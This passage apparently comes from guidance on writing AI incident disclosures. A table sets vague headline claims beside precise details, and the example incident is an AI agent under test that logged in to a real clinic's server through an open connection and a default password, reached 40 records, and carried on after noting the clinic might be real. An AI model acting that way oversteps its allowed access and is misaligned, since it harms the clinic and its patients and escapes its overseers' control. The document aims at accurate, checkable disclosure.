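| "Our most powerful AI" | "Our unreleased model" | The boast tells nobody how hard the attack was |
| "Went rogue" | What the prompt allowed, what the agent wrote and what it did next | A safety researcher can judge propensity without guessing at a motive |
| "Escaped its secure sandbox" | The open connection and the missing monitor | An engineer can see which barriers failed, and that the agent broke none of them |
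| "Hacked" | "Logged in with a default password" | This shows how little skill the attack needed |
| "A hospital" | One server at a clinic and 40 records | Readers can judge the harm |
| No account of human involvement | Who chose the goal and how long the agent worked alone | This answers the question about autonomy |
| No confidence level | 80%, and the result that would lower it | Others can test the lab's explanation |
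| No frequency | 19 logins in 50 reruns | One run can't show how often the model behaves this way |
| No trend | An admission that the lab has not tested other models | Readers won't mistake one case for a pattern |
| No evidence to check | Indicators for the clinic now, and a log with a date | The victim can act before the public sees the details |

The report is much longer than the original, and most journalists would quote only one line of it, so the lab should write that line itself: "An AI we were testing logged in to a real clinic through a connection we had left open, and carried on after noting that the clinic might be real."
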